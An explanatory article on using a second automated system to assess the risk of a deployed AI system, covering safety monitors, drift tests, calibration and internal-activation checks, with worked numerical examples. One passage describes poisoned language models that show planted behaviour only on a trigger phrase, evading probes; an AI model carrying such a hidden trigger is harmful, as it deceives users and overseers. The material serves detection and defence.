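# Using one AI system to assess the risk of another

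## What it means for one AI system to assess another

An AI system in use (the subject system) can run alongside a second automated system (the assessor) that estimates how likely the subject system is to fail or cause harm. The assessor runs one or more checks, which many engineers call monitors. Each check is an automated test on a single signal, such as the brightness of a camera image or the confidence score that comes with an answer. Versions of this arrangement exist for cars, aircraft, industrial robots and chatbots.

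In a car that reads road signs with a camera, the subject system receives an image and outputs a label, such as "speed limit 30". The assessor receives the same image, perhaps along with the label and some of the numbers computed inside the subject system, and returns a risk score. If the score is low, the car acts on the label. If it is high, the car can reject the label and carry on as before, switch to a fallback such as a stored map of speed limits, or call on the driver.

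Those alternatives often have serious drawbacks. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the obvious fallback is a simpler controller that works without the suspect component, but that engineers can rarely build one when only machine learning can interpret the images. The remaining options are a human driver, who may react too slowly, and an emergency stop, which is dangerous on a motorway. Timing also matters, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends that designers specify five things for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event.

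### Risk is more than the chance of error

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for estimating risk continually after deployment, build on the definition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and write risk as expected harm:

$$R = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes, $p(\omega)$ is the probability of an outcome and $L(\omega)$ is the size of the harm it brings. A rare outcome can add more to the risk than a common one if its harm is large enough. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) compares a sign reader that reads a 30 limit as a 20 limit with one that reads a stop sign as a 30 limit. Suppose the first mistake happens once in 100 signs and does 1 unit of harm, and the second happens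 once in 10,000 signs and does 1,000 units. The first contributes 0.01 to the sum and the second contributes 0.1, which is ten times as much even though the mistake is a hundred times rarer.

Most checks estimate only the probability that an output is wrong, not $R$. Some do not give a probability at all. According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant components, runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint. Engineers can estimate an error rate from labelled test data alone, but to estimate harm they have to know what the surrounding machine does with the output and who is nearby. The same model therefore poses different risks in different places. Even CENTRY, which aims to estimate $R$, does not observe the harm or the probabilities directly, and someone still has to specify how much each harm counts in the domain.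 A product's "risk score" may not account for severity at all.

### Why people delegate the job

Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome used to score a prediction. Engineers have it when they test a car's sign reader because somebody labelled the test data. Nobody has labelled the signs the car encounters on the road, and the car would not need a sign reader if those labels were available. An assessor therefore has to rely on indirect signals while the car is driving.

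Ordinary software monitoring does not catch a model's wrong labels, because they are as valid as data as the right ones. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes these as silent failures, in which the service stays up and returns well-formed answers while their quality declines. More testing before release helps only to a limited extent, because after release the incoming data can change, an upstream data source can break, and the relationships the model learned can stop holding.

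People could review the outputs themselves, but that is slow and expensive. *JudgeLM* (2023), a paper on training language models to grade other language models, describes crowdsourced human comparison as the more reliable way to evaluate chatbots, but costly and inefficient. In a moving car, no reviewer can approve each video frame before the car acts on it.

Naveed and colleagues found that tools now largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. They also found little evidence on how well any of this works. Of 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

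### Three lines of work

The oldest line of work is the engineering of dependable systems. In part 7 of its functional-safety standard 61508, the standards body IEC (2000) describes a "safety bag", an external monitor that is built to a different specification, runs on an independent computer, and keeps the main computer out of unsafe states. The safety bag has to establish only that the main computer's actions are safe, not that they are correct, which is much easier.

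In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the logic with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified component stops it from adding, altering or deleting items and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

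There may be no way to test whether a flight command is correct, so the Simplex architecture that Sha describes checks only whether the aircraft would stay within its stability margin if it executed the command. The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler second controller, derived from the older 747, can stabilise.

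All of this depends on the check being much simpler than the task. That holds for many robots. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a platform that must not hit people. The check compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser sensor. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a web page from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, lists applications of the laboratory's rule-based monitors to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. Camera images don't allow such a simple check, because nobody can write a rule over pixel values that picks out a pedestrian. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that researchers responded with monitors that learn statistical patterns from data. This replaced the simple,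 verifiable check with another learned model, which makes errors of its own, some of which the subject system may share.

A second line of research grew out of dissatisfaction with benchmarks. A test score of 90% doesn't show whether the system will fail on the next case. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed an "assessor model", written $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$, which learns from records of earlier tests to estimate the probability of result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ meets situation $\mu$. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, give the example of an assessor that predicts the safety outcome of a self-driving car's journey before it begins. Such an assessor doesn't need the car's output or the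 ability to run its system, so an outside auditor could build one.

The third line of work uses language models to judge other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared language models' verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. This result made automated judging credible, but agreement with people's preferences is weaker evidence that a judge is right than agreement with ground truth, because people can prefer a fluent wrong answer.

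*JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for AI judges, covers general models given a judging prompt, models with extra training in judging, and groups of models that judge together. Many of these judges choose the better of two answers, while reward models, which developers train on human preferences, score each answer separately. Separate scoring suits runtime assessment better because a system in use usually produces only one answer.

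### Where an assessor can look, and when

Dario and colleagues complain that these research communities have worked mostly in isolation, each watching a different part of the system. Their classification and the survey by Ferreira and colleagues together give four main places to look.

| Place | What the check tests | Sign-reader example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Whether the system is within the conditions it was designed for | Night driving, when the design covers daylight only | Failures within those conditions |
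| Input data | Whether the input resembles the training data | A sign with water drops on the lens | Ordinary-looking inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Model internals | Whether values inside the network follow their usual pattern | An unfamiliar pattern of active neurons | Failures that leave no trace in the layer under watch |
| Outputs | Whether answers are confident and consistent | A label that flickers between 30 and 80 | Steady, confident errors |

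The stated conditions in the first row are the operational design domain. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, but the model won't necessarily get it wrong. A good model handles some unfamiliar inputs well, and any model fails on some familiar ones. Dario and colleagues therefore use a separate term, model scope, for the set of inputs on which a particular model is in fact correct. A separate team can build a check on inputs alone without touching the model. For the same reason, as Ferreira and colleagues note, the check is a poor guide to which inputs that model gets wrong.

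Other sensors can also provide evidence. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that an object stands where the camera system placed it, but not the number painted on a sign.

An assessor can also work either before or after the subject system runs. The usual way to reject doubtful answers is to run the model and discard any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) object that this requires well-calibrated confidence, which language models generally lack. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. Using a threshold also means running the model on cases it will fail. The assessors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead estimate the chance of success on each task without running the subject system. An operator can then send a hard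 case to a different model or to a person.

An assessor that judges afterwards has more information because it can see the output, but its judgment comes too late if the output has already moved a robot arm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use "assessor" only for systems that predict in advance, and call systems that check outcomes afterwards "verifiers". In the wider sense, both are assessors, and so is a language-model judge.

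### Counting what a check does

When a check either accepts or rejects each case, there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the sign reader handles 100 signs and gets 20 wrong:

| | Check rejects | Check accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject system wrong | 15 (caught errors) | 5 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Subject system right | 8 (false alarms) | 72 (correct passes) | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

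Guerin and colleagues turn these counts into three measures. Safety gain is the share of all cases in which the subject system was wrong and the check rejected the case, here 0.15. Residual hazard is the share in which the subject system was wrong and the check accepted the case, here 0.05. Availability cost is the share in which the subject system was right and the check rejected the case, here 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the error rate without the check, here 0.20. Coverage, the fraction of failures the check catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Of the 77 labels the car still acts on, 5 are wrong, so the error rate among labels it acts on falls from 20% to about 6.5%.

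The counts are a special case of a more general definition:

$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^{S}_{f}(x_i)\right)$$

The safety score for case $x_i$ is $R^{S}_{f}(x_i)$ when the subject system $f$ works alone and $R^{S}_{(f,m)}(x_i)$ when the check $m$ is in place. In the simple version, a case scores 0 if an error gets through and 1 otherwise. Catching an error raises that case's score from 0 to 1 and no other scores change, so the average difference between the two scores is the share of cases in which the check catches an error. A fuller version can also account for severity by giving a missed stop sign a much worse score than a misread speed limit.

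None of the three measures is very informative alone. A check that rejected all 100 signs would have the maximum safety gain, 0.20, and no residual hazard, but it would also reject all 80 correct labels. A similar problem can be hard to see in published figures. Guerin and colleagues tested two deliberately simple checks on a small image classifier, using test images with altered brightness. One check, built on the classifier's own internal features, had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. Those figures imply that it caught about 23% of the errors and rejected about 23% of the correct answers, which is no better than rejecting images at random. The other, built on a separate network, caught about 57% of the errors but rejected 45% of the correct answers.

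The choice of what to count matters just as much. In a driving simulator, the same researchers had a pedestrian step out from between parked cars in 53 runs, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare in the camera image. The check stopped the car whenever image contrast fell too low or detected objects jumped about implausibly. It did well when judged by detection errors, catching about three quarters of them while reducing availability by 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and by that measure availability fell by 80%, because each emergency stop ended the run and a single false alarm could rule out all the driving that remained.

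In the third experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. The check removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on whether it rejected unsafe sites, but about a third when scored on where the drone finally came down. When the check wrongly rejected a good site, the drone sometimes had no other safe one, and the default was to cut the motors and open a parachute over whatever lay below.

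## Checking the data that reaches the system

The easiest checks for an assessor to run look only at the incoming data, before the subject system produces an answer. Engineers write the first of these as plain rules. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer et al., 2023), a safety plan for AI in radiology, lists a typical set for a model that reads scans. The file must hold the right kind of scan, its metadata must name a body part the model covers, the scanner settings must be within specified bounds, and noise and motion blur must be within the vendor's limits. Without such rules, a chest model given a knee X-ray may well return a normal-looking chest report.

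The rules for records in a table are simpler still. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in finance, online retail and industrial technology. The practitioners' teams counted missing values, tracked the smallest and largest value in each column, and checked that tables had refreshed on time. Some also wrote rules based on facts about the world, such as that a customer's age lies between 0 and 120. Such rules rarely raise false alarms, because an age of 212 is an error whatever the training data looked like.

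Rules that check individual records cannot detect missing ones. One team joined and filtered its data, and noticed only after a few months that a filter had excluded a quarter of it. The remaining records could all have passed every range rule. Counting rows before and after the filter would have exposed the fault.

The operational design domain also provides rules about the conditions in which the system operates. For a camera system that finds the runway during a landing, Dario and colleagues defined part of the domain as ranges for six numbers. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of roll. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can supply these numbers, so the check does not depend on the image. The domain also required clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset did not record weather.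 The check therefore covered only position and attitude, and an aircraft within all six ranges would have passed even in fog.

### Tests on a batch of records

A batch of data can change as a whole even when every record in it is valid. Suppose a bank trained a credit model on applicants in four income bands of equal size, and this month's applicants are poorer. The mix of applicants now differs from the one in the training data, which is called a distribution shift. The bank may have to wait 12 months to find out who defaults. Until then, it has to rely on input checks like the ones below, or on estimates of accuracy made without labels.

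Banks commonly measure such changes with the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share $e_i$ of training records that fell in bin $i$ with the share $a_i$ of new records that fall there:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

A term is zero if the share has not moved and positive if it has, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A gain in one bin therefore cannot cancel a loss in another. Here is the sum for applicants who move from 25% in each band to 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

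| Income band | Expected $e$ | Actual $a$ | $a - e$ | $\ln(a/e)$ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.228 |

The index is about 0.23. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, trace the customary thresholds to a textbook by Lewis. An index below 0.1 means the population has not changed substantially, 0.1 to 0.25 means it has changed a little, and 0.25 or above means it has changed substantially. On that scale, the bank's applicant population has changed a little, though the index is just short of the threshold for a substantial change. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, uses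 an alarm threshold of 0.2, which he calls the standard industry setting, and the same applicants would set off that alarm.

Neither scale has a deep justification. The highest and lowest bands both changed by 15 percentage points, yet the band that shrank contributes nearly twice as much to the index as the band that grew. If the shrinking band had emptied completely, the index would have been infinite. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the thresholds also don't depend on the number of records or bins. Even when nothing has changed, an index over $k$ bins averages roughly $(k-1)/m$ for a batch of $m$ records, if the training set is large. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

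Singh measured the consequence on a public dataset of personal incomes. The 30 daily batches were drawn from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and batches of 50 records, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days at 100 records, about 12 days at 150 and 1.6 days at 200. Checking data hourly instead of daily makes the batches smaller, which can be enough to make the index useless.

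The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For each value, it compares the share of old records at or below that value with the share of new ones, and it takes the largest gap. In the income example, the largest gap is 0.20, because 70% of new applicants fall in the two lower bands, compared with 50% in training. The test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. A gap of 0.20 could easily be due to chance with 50 applicants in each sample, but almost certainly not with 500.

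Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can then reject stability over a difference that hardly anyone would act on. Du Pisanie and colleagues take a training set of 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a new sample of the same size with 50.5% men. The test puts the probability of such a gap at 0.15% and rejects stability, while the PSI for the same change is about 0.0001. The test also assumes that values have an order, so it does not suit a column that records whether a customer applied at a branch, online or by phone. It is still popular. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry documents, lists 19 that use the test to detect data drift and nine that use the PSI.

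A classifier two-sample test turns the comparison into a prediction task. Engineers label each record as old or new, train a classifier to tell the two apart, and score it on records held back from training. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random new record as more likely to be new than a random old one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and Singh set the alarm at 0.6. Because the classifier receives whole records, a flexible one can in principle detect a change in the relationship between columns, such as young applicants now having high incomes, even if ages and incomes each keep the same distribution. Singh used logistic regression, which adds up one contribution per column and would miss such a change.

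When Singh gradually shifted the age column by between 5 and 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and the classifier on up to 46%. Shifting one column favours a test that checks one column at a time, so the ranking might not hold for more complex changes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's false-alarm rate, at most 0.4 days in 30, also looks too low. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on a single column, and the dataset has 14 columns. If the columns were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm on about half of all days.

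The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which also means missing more real changes. In the summary, Singh credits the correction with a large reduction in false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it.

### Tests on a single input

A car has to check each road sign image as it arrives, so it needs a test that works on a single image rather than a batch of 200. The simplest tests of this kind don't use the model. Dario and colleagues, adapting earlier work on aircraft, compute four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of sharp edges. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property and mark off the most extreme values, for instance the outermost 1%. An incoming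 image fails if any of its four values lies in the marked-off region.

A dark, blurred or washed-out image is likely to fail. If the cut-offs exclude 1% of training images on each property, up to 4% of ordinary images will fail too. The choice of cut-off therefore affects how many false alarms occur, as it does when checking a batch.

A test of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges responds to an image's form, not its content. If the highway authority introduces a new kind of sign, a photograph of it in ordinary light will have normal values for all four. Researchers call a change of form a covariate shift and a change of content a semantic shift. Detecting a semantic shift takes more elaborate tools, such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that an image is unlike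 the training data.

### Checks on the training data

All of these tests use the training data to define what is normal, so faults in that data carry over into the tests. Some of these faults are easy to find. When Dario and colleagues applied their landing rules to a public set of 12,212 training images, only 64% were inside the operational design domain, and they discarded the rest. A test fitted to the full set would have accepted approaches that the system was not designed for.

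Contamination and poisoning are harder to find. A language model's training data is contaminated when it includes the questions later used to test the model, which makes the test scores too high. It is poisoned when someone has planted examples to make the model misbehave. Few outsiders can search the training data of a large model, so they have to test the finished model for traces. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, do this with the probability that a model assigns to a text:

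$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token, a word or piece of a word, and each factor is the model's probability for that token given the tokens before it. A model tends to assign unusually high probability to text it has trained on, so a contamination probe uses this probability to score suspect texts and texts known to be clean. It then measures how well the scores separate the two groups, using the AUC and the share of contaminated texts it catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

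A high score is only a reason to look further, because a model also assigns high probability to merely predictable text, such as a standard legal notice. A low score on a few suspect texts doesn't rule out a problem either. A poisoned model may show the planted behaviour only in response to a particular phrase, and a probe without that phrase will miss it. Nathanson and colleagues therefore treat the results as signals for triage, not as certification.

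The framework adds a more definite check, a cryptographic hash of each model file. In a trial with an open-weight language model of 20 billion parameters, a file with one altered byte failed the check and the loader refused it. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the publisher released, but the hash will also match if the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

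Even with sound reference data, a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would be a poor detector of errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made this case in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test images. As the researchers raised the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The images do not become out-of-distribution at any obvious step, and the classifier gets many of them right at every step.

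At those accuracies, a classifier given 1,000 original images and 1,000 from the first brightness step makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images. An assessor with a perfect test for brightening would reject every brightened image and accept every original. It would catch the 196 errors, which are 76% of the total, but miss the other 63 and discard 804 correct answers. In the measures from the previous section, that is a safety gain of 0.098, a residual hazard of about 0.03 and an availability cost of 0.40.

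Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation on 54 combinations of network and test data. Images of things the network has no label for are the most favourable case for the detector, since the network's every answer on them is wrong. Even then, a perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the combinations, because the network also erred on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, and it also rejected many correct answers. One of the networks even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

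Unfamiliar inputs don't always produce wrong outputs, and familiar ones sometimes do, so engineers choosing a check should also consider which of the two problems it detects well. When the researchers compared six published detectors, the results differed depending on whether they scored the detectors on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors. Developers usually have labelled test data and can run the model on it, so they have little excuse for reporting only how well a detector finds unfamiliar inputs.

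The same gap exists for batches. A shift alarm often leads a team to retrain its model. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested whether this helps. They generated 500 data streams of 1,000 records from each of four synthetic benchmarks, with one abrupt change near the middle of each stream. Their models learned continually, and an alarm also reset the model to an untrained state. Detection clearly helped in the benchmark where the change reversed the correct answers. In one where the change was slight, error was higher on streams where the detector correctly found the change than on streams where it missed it. False alarms usually did harm. Error rose with their number in 26 of 36 combinations of benchmark, model and detector, and fell in two. Resetting is a drastic response, and a team that investigated an alarm without resetting the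 model would lose only time.

### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

Vaquet and Hinder use the standard distinction between virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, and real drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. Real drift can happen without any change in the inputs, and then no test on the inputs can detect it, however much data the test uses.

The simplest problem that the tests in this section can miss is a change in what a label means. Banks choose their own definition of default, usually three missed payments in 12 months. If a bank changed this to two, many customers whom the model had rightly scored as safe would count as defaulters. Their ages, incomes and debts would not have changed, so the data would still pass every test. Similarly, Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a model for predicting repayment can appear stable while inflation or higher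 interest rates make customers less able to pay.

*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, lists changes in diagnostic guidelines, coding systems and laboratory assays among the causes of shifting data. Under a new guideline, the same patient record may call for a different diagnosis. Data can also drift within a vulnerable subgroup while the totals stay stable, according to the framework. Unlike a guideline change, this drift could be detected by testing the subgroup alone, if it included enough patients.

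A test can detect that the inputs have changed without showing why. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's file to send out advertising. Every customer gains an enquiry and appears riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The stability index would rise, and the bank would have to find out by other means whether its customers had changed or the enquiry count was now measuring something else.

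### What deployed monitoring catches and misses

In six of the seven focus group sessions that Leest and colleagues ran, the dominant kind of failure was faulty data, such as corrupted, missing or out-of-date values. Simple rules are well suited to catching such faults if someone has put them at the right point in the pipeline, but often nobody had. One practitioner discovered that a column had been arriving empty only after noticing that the model was producing far fewer predictions than usual. Another described spending two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how source data entered the pipeline.

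Participants in two sessions said that broad monitoring produced many false positives. One of these teams got a clearer signal by treating a shift as important only when several measures moved together, such as the share of missing values in a column and the distribution of the model's predictions. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found similar complaints. Seventy percent had encountered problems while their systems were running, and respondents reported difficulty setting alert thresholds, as well as alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because so many alerts are trivial.

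*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The paper's detector needed no labels. It compared a network's predictions for recent patients with the network's predictions for earlier ones, so it responded to changes in the data only if they affected the predictions.

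The detector picked up changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests one hospital ran. Doctors use these blood tests to look for heart failure and blood clots. The changes mattered, because the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector did not detect an upgrade of the troponin test, which measures a marker of heart damage, at two other hospitals. It also did not detect the COVID-19 pandemic when the researchers treated the whole period as one block, although a moving 14-day window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. The troponin upgrade may have gone undetected because it made no difference to the predictions, or because it changed which predictions were right without changing their overall distribution.

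That study replayed old records, and there is little evidence from live clinical use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, itself a simulation, cites only a few recent reports of monitoring in operation. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," and in most of the focus groups, teams still relied on product staff and analysts to spot outputs that looked wrong.

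## Checking the condition of the model

A model may no longer work properly even if its input data passes every check. Model health means whether the running model still behaves as it did when its developers tested it. A faulty update can degrade the model, the software that serves it can mishandle requests, and a defective chip can miscalculate without raising an error. A customer who pays for one model over the internet may receive answers from a cheaper one. Banerjee and Raju list software updates and hardware modifications among the reasons a system's risk keeps changing after release.

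A model with stale knowledge behaves exactly as it did in testing, but the correct answers have changed since then. A language model trained before an election, for example, will keep naming the previous president. Comparing the model with its past behaviour cannot reveal this, so someone has to supply up-to-date answers to check it against. The file hash from the previous section does not help either, because it still matches when the model is stale or when a sound model is running on a defective chip.

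### Confidence and calibration

The easiest signal to collect is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model outputs the label with the highest number, $\hat{y}$, and that number is its confidence, $\hat{p}$. The model is calibrated if its answers at each confidence level $c$ are right that fraction of the time:

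$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = c) = c$$

Engineers test this by sorting labelled cases into groups by confidence. Suppose the sign reader labels 1,000 signs with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Signs | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 558 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 | |

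This reader is overconfident at every level. Weighting the gap at each level by that level's share of the signs gives $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.06$, which researchers call the expected calibration error. A common fix is to divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident in every prediction. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits their labelled data, so the fix is reliable only on similar data.

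A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A reader that gave every label a confidence of 0.81 would be perfectly calibrated on these signs, but no threshold could pick out its errors. The overconfident reader in the table is more useful for finding errors, because rejecting its 100 least confident labels removes 58 of its 190 errors, along with 42 correct labels. If an assessor only rejects answers, the confidence scores just need to be in the right order. If it reports a probability of failure, they also need to be calibrated.

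A network's confidence is least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the labels the network knows, even when the camera is pointing at an advertisement. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that training doesn't teach a network to be less confident on new kinds of input, and proposes looking at the values inside the network instead.

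### Values inside the network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, called neurons, each of which computes a number. Henzinger and colleagues assume that, in layers near the output, these numbers are similar for inputs of the same class. For each class, their method records the range of each neuron's values on training examples that the network classified correctly. These ranges form a box, and the method rejects a new answer if the neurons' values fall outside the box for the predicted class.

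The worked example has two neurons and two classes. Across four examples of the first class, the first neuron's values run from 0.30 to 0.52 and the second's from 0.45 to 0.51. For the other class, the ranges are 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns a new input to the first class, the check accepts the answer when the neurons' values are 0.40 and 0.50, but rejects it when they are 0.20 and 0.40, because both are outside that class's ranges. The check stores two numbers per neuron and makes at most two comparisons for each, so it is fast enough to run alongside the network.

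Examples of one class often form several separate groups, and one box around them all would also enclose the empty space between them. The method therefore sorts each class's examples into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The researchers found that the check missed fewer novel inputs when they left out misclassified training examples.

A value outside every box shows only that the network is in a state it never reached on the correct examples. The answer may still be right, particularly if there were few examples. A value inside a box proves even less, because parts of the box may be far from any example. Adding examples can only enlarge the boxes, and a single unusual example can make a box much larger. Engineers can widen the boxes deliberately to reduce false alarms, but then the check misses more errors.

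Dario and colleagues built such a check for the runway detector from the previous section. On ordinary test images, the detector was wrong about 20% of the time. The check caught about a fifth of these errors (a safety gain of 0.040) and rejected about 8% of the correct answers (an availability cost of 0.066). Their simple test of brightness, saturation, entropy and edges had almost the same safety gain, 0.041, but an availability cost of 0.150.

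The comparison reversed when the researchers corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The box check caught only 6% of those errors, while rejecting 46% of the images the detector got right. Rejecting images at random would have worked better. The simple image test rejected every noisy image, which removed all the errors along with the few correct answers. The box check may have failed because it examines the values behind each runway the detector reports. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, there may be nothing to examine.

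### Repeated and related answers

Other checks look for inconsistent answers. A model should read the same number on a sign in successive video frames, and a runway it detects should not vanish for one frame and return in the next. Dario and colleagues describe checks on the position and shape of detected objects, and on whether objects flicker in and out. Someone who knows the application has to write these rules, since a van can hide a pedestrian but not a runway.

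A still image or a written question has no next frame to check against, so engineers produce several answers and compare them. They can train several networks, or run one network repeatedly with a different random set of neurons switched off each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. With a language model, they can ask the same question several times in different words. If the question has only one right answer and the model's answers disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

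Agreement among a model's answers is much weaker evidence. A language model with outdated knowledge will name the former president however the question is worded. A sign reader that learned to read a certain 80 sign as a 30 may compute typical internal values for a 30, report high confidence and repeat the mistake in every frame. A check based on the model's own confidence or activations is subject to the same mistakes, because the same training produced these signals and the answers. A chip fault can also distort both the answer and the confidence score. These signals can help when a model has difficulty with an input, but they offer little protection against an error that the model makes without any sign of difficulty.

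### Estimating accuracy with few or no labels

Engineers can also use a model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy across a whole batch. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. The sign reader in the table has an average confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.81, so the estimate is six points too high. Engineers can subtract six points from next month's estimate, but this works only if the overconfidence has stayed the same. If fog cuts accuracy to 0.60 and average confidence only to 0.80, the corrected estimate is 0.74, which is still 14 points too high.

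Other methods replace this assumption with different ones. One reweights the results of earlier tests to match the new mix of cases. Suppose the credit model of the bank in the previous section was wrong about 20, 10, 8 and 5% of applicants in the four income bands. If each band has the same number of applicants, the overall error rate is 10.75%. When the mix changes to 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the estimate rises to 13.1%. This method works if applicants within a band are as hard to judge as before, but fails if the bank changes its definition of default.

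A second model can label the new cases, and engineers can count how often the two models disagree. The disagreement rate is a good estimate of the error rate only if the second model is nearly always right. When both models make the same mistake, they agree, so the error isn't counted. Many teams use cruder proxies. A 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues describes using shifts in the inputs or in the mix of predictions as proxies for accuracy when labels are missing.

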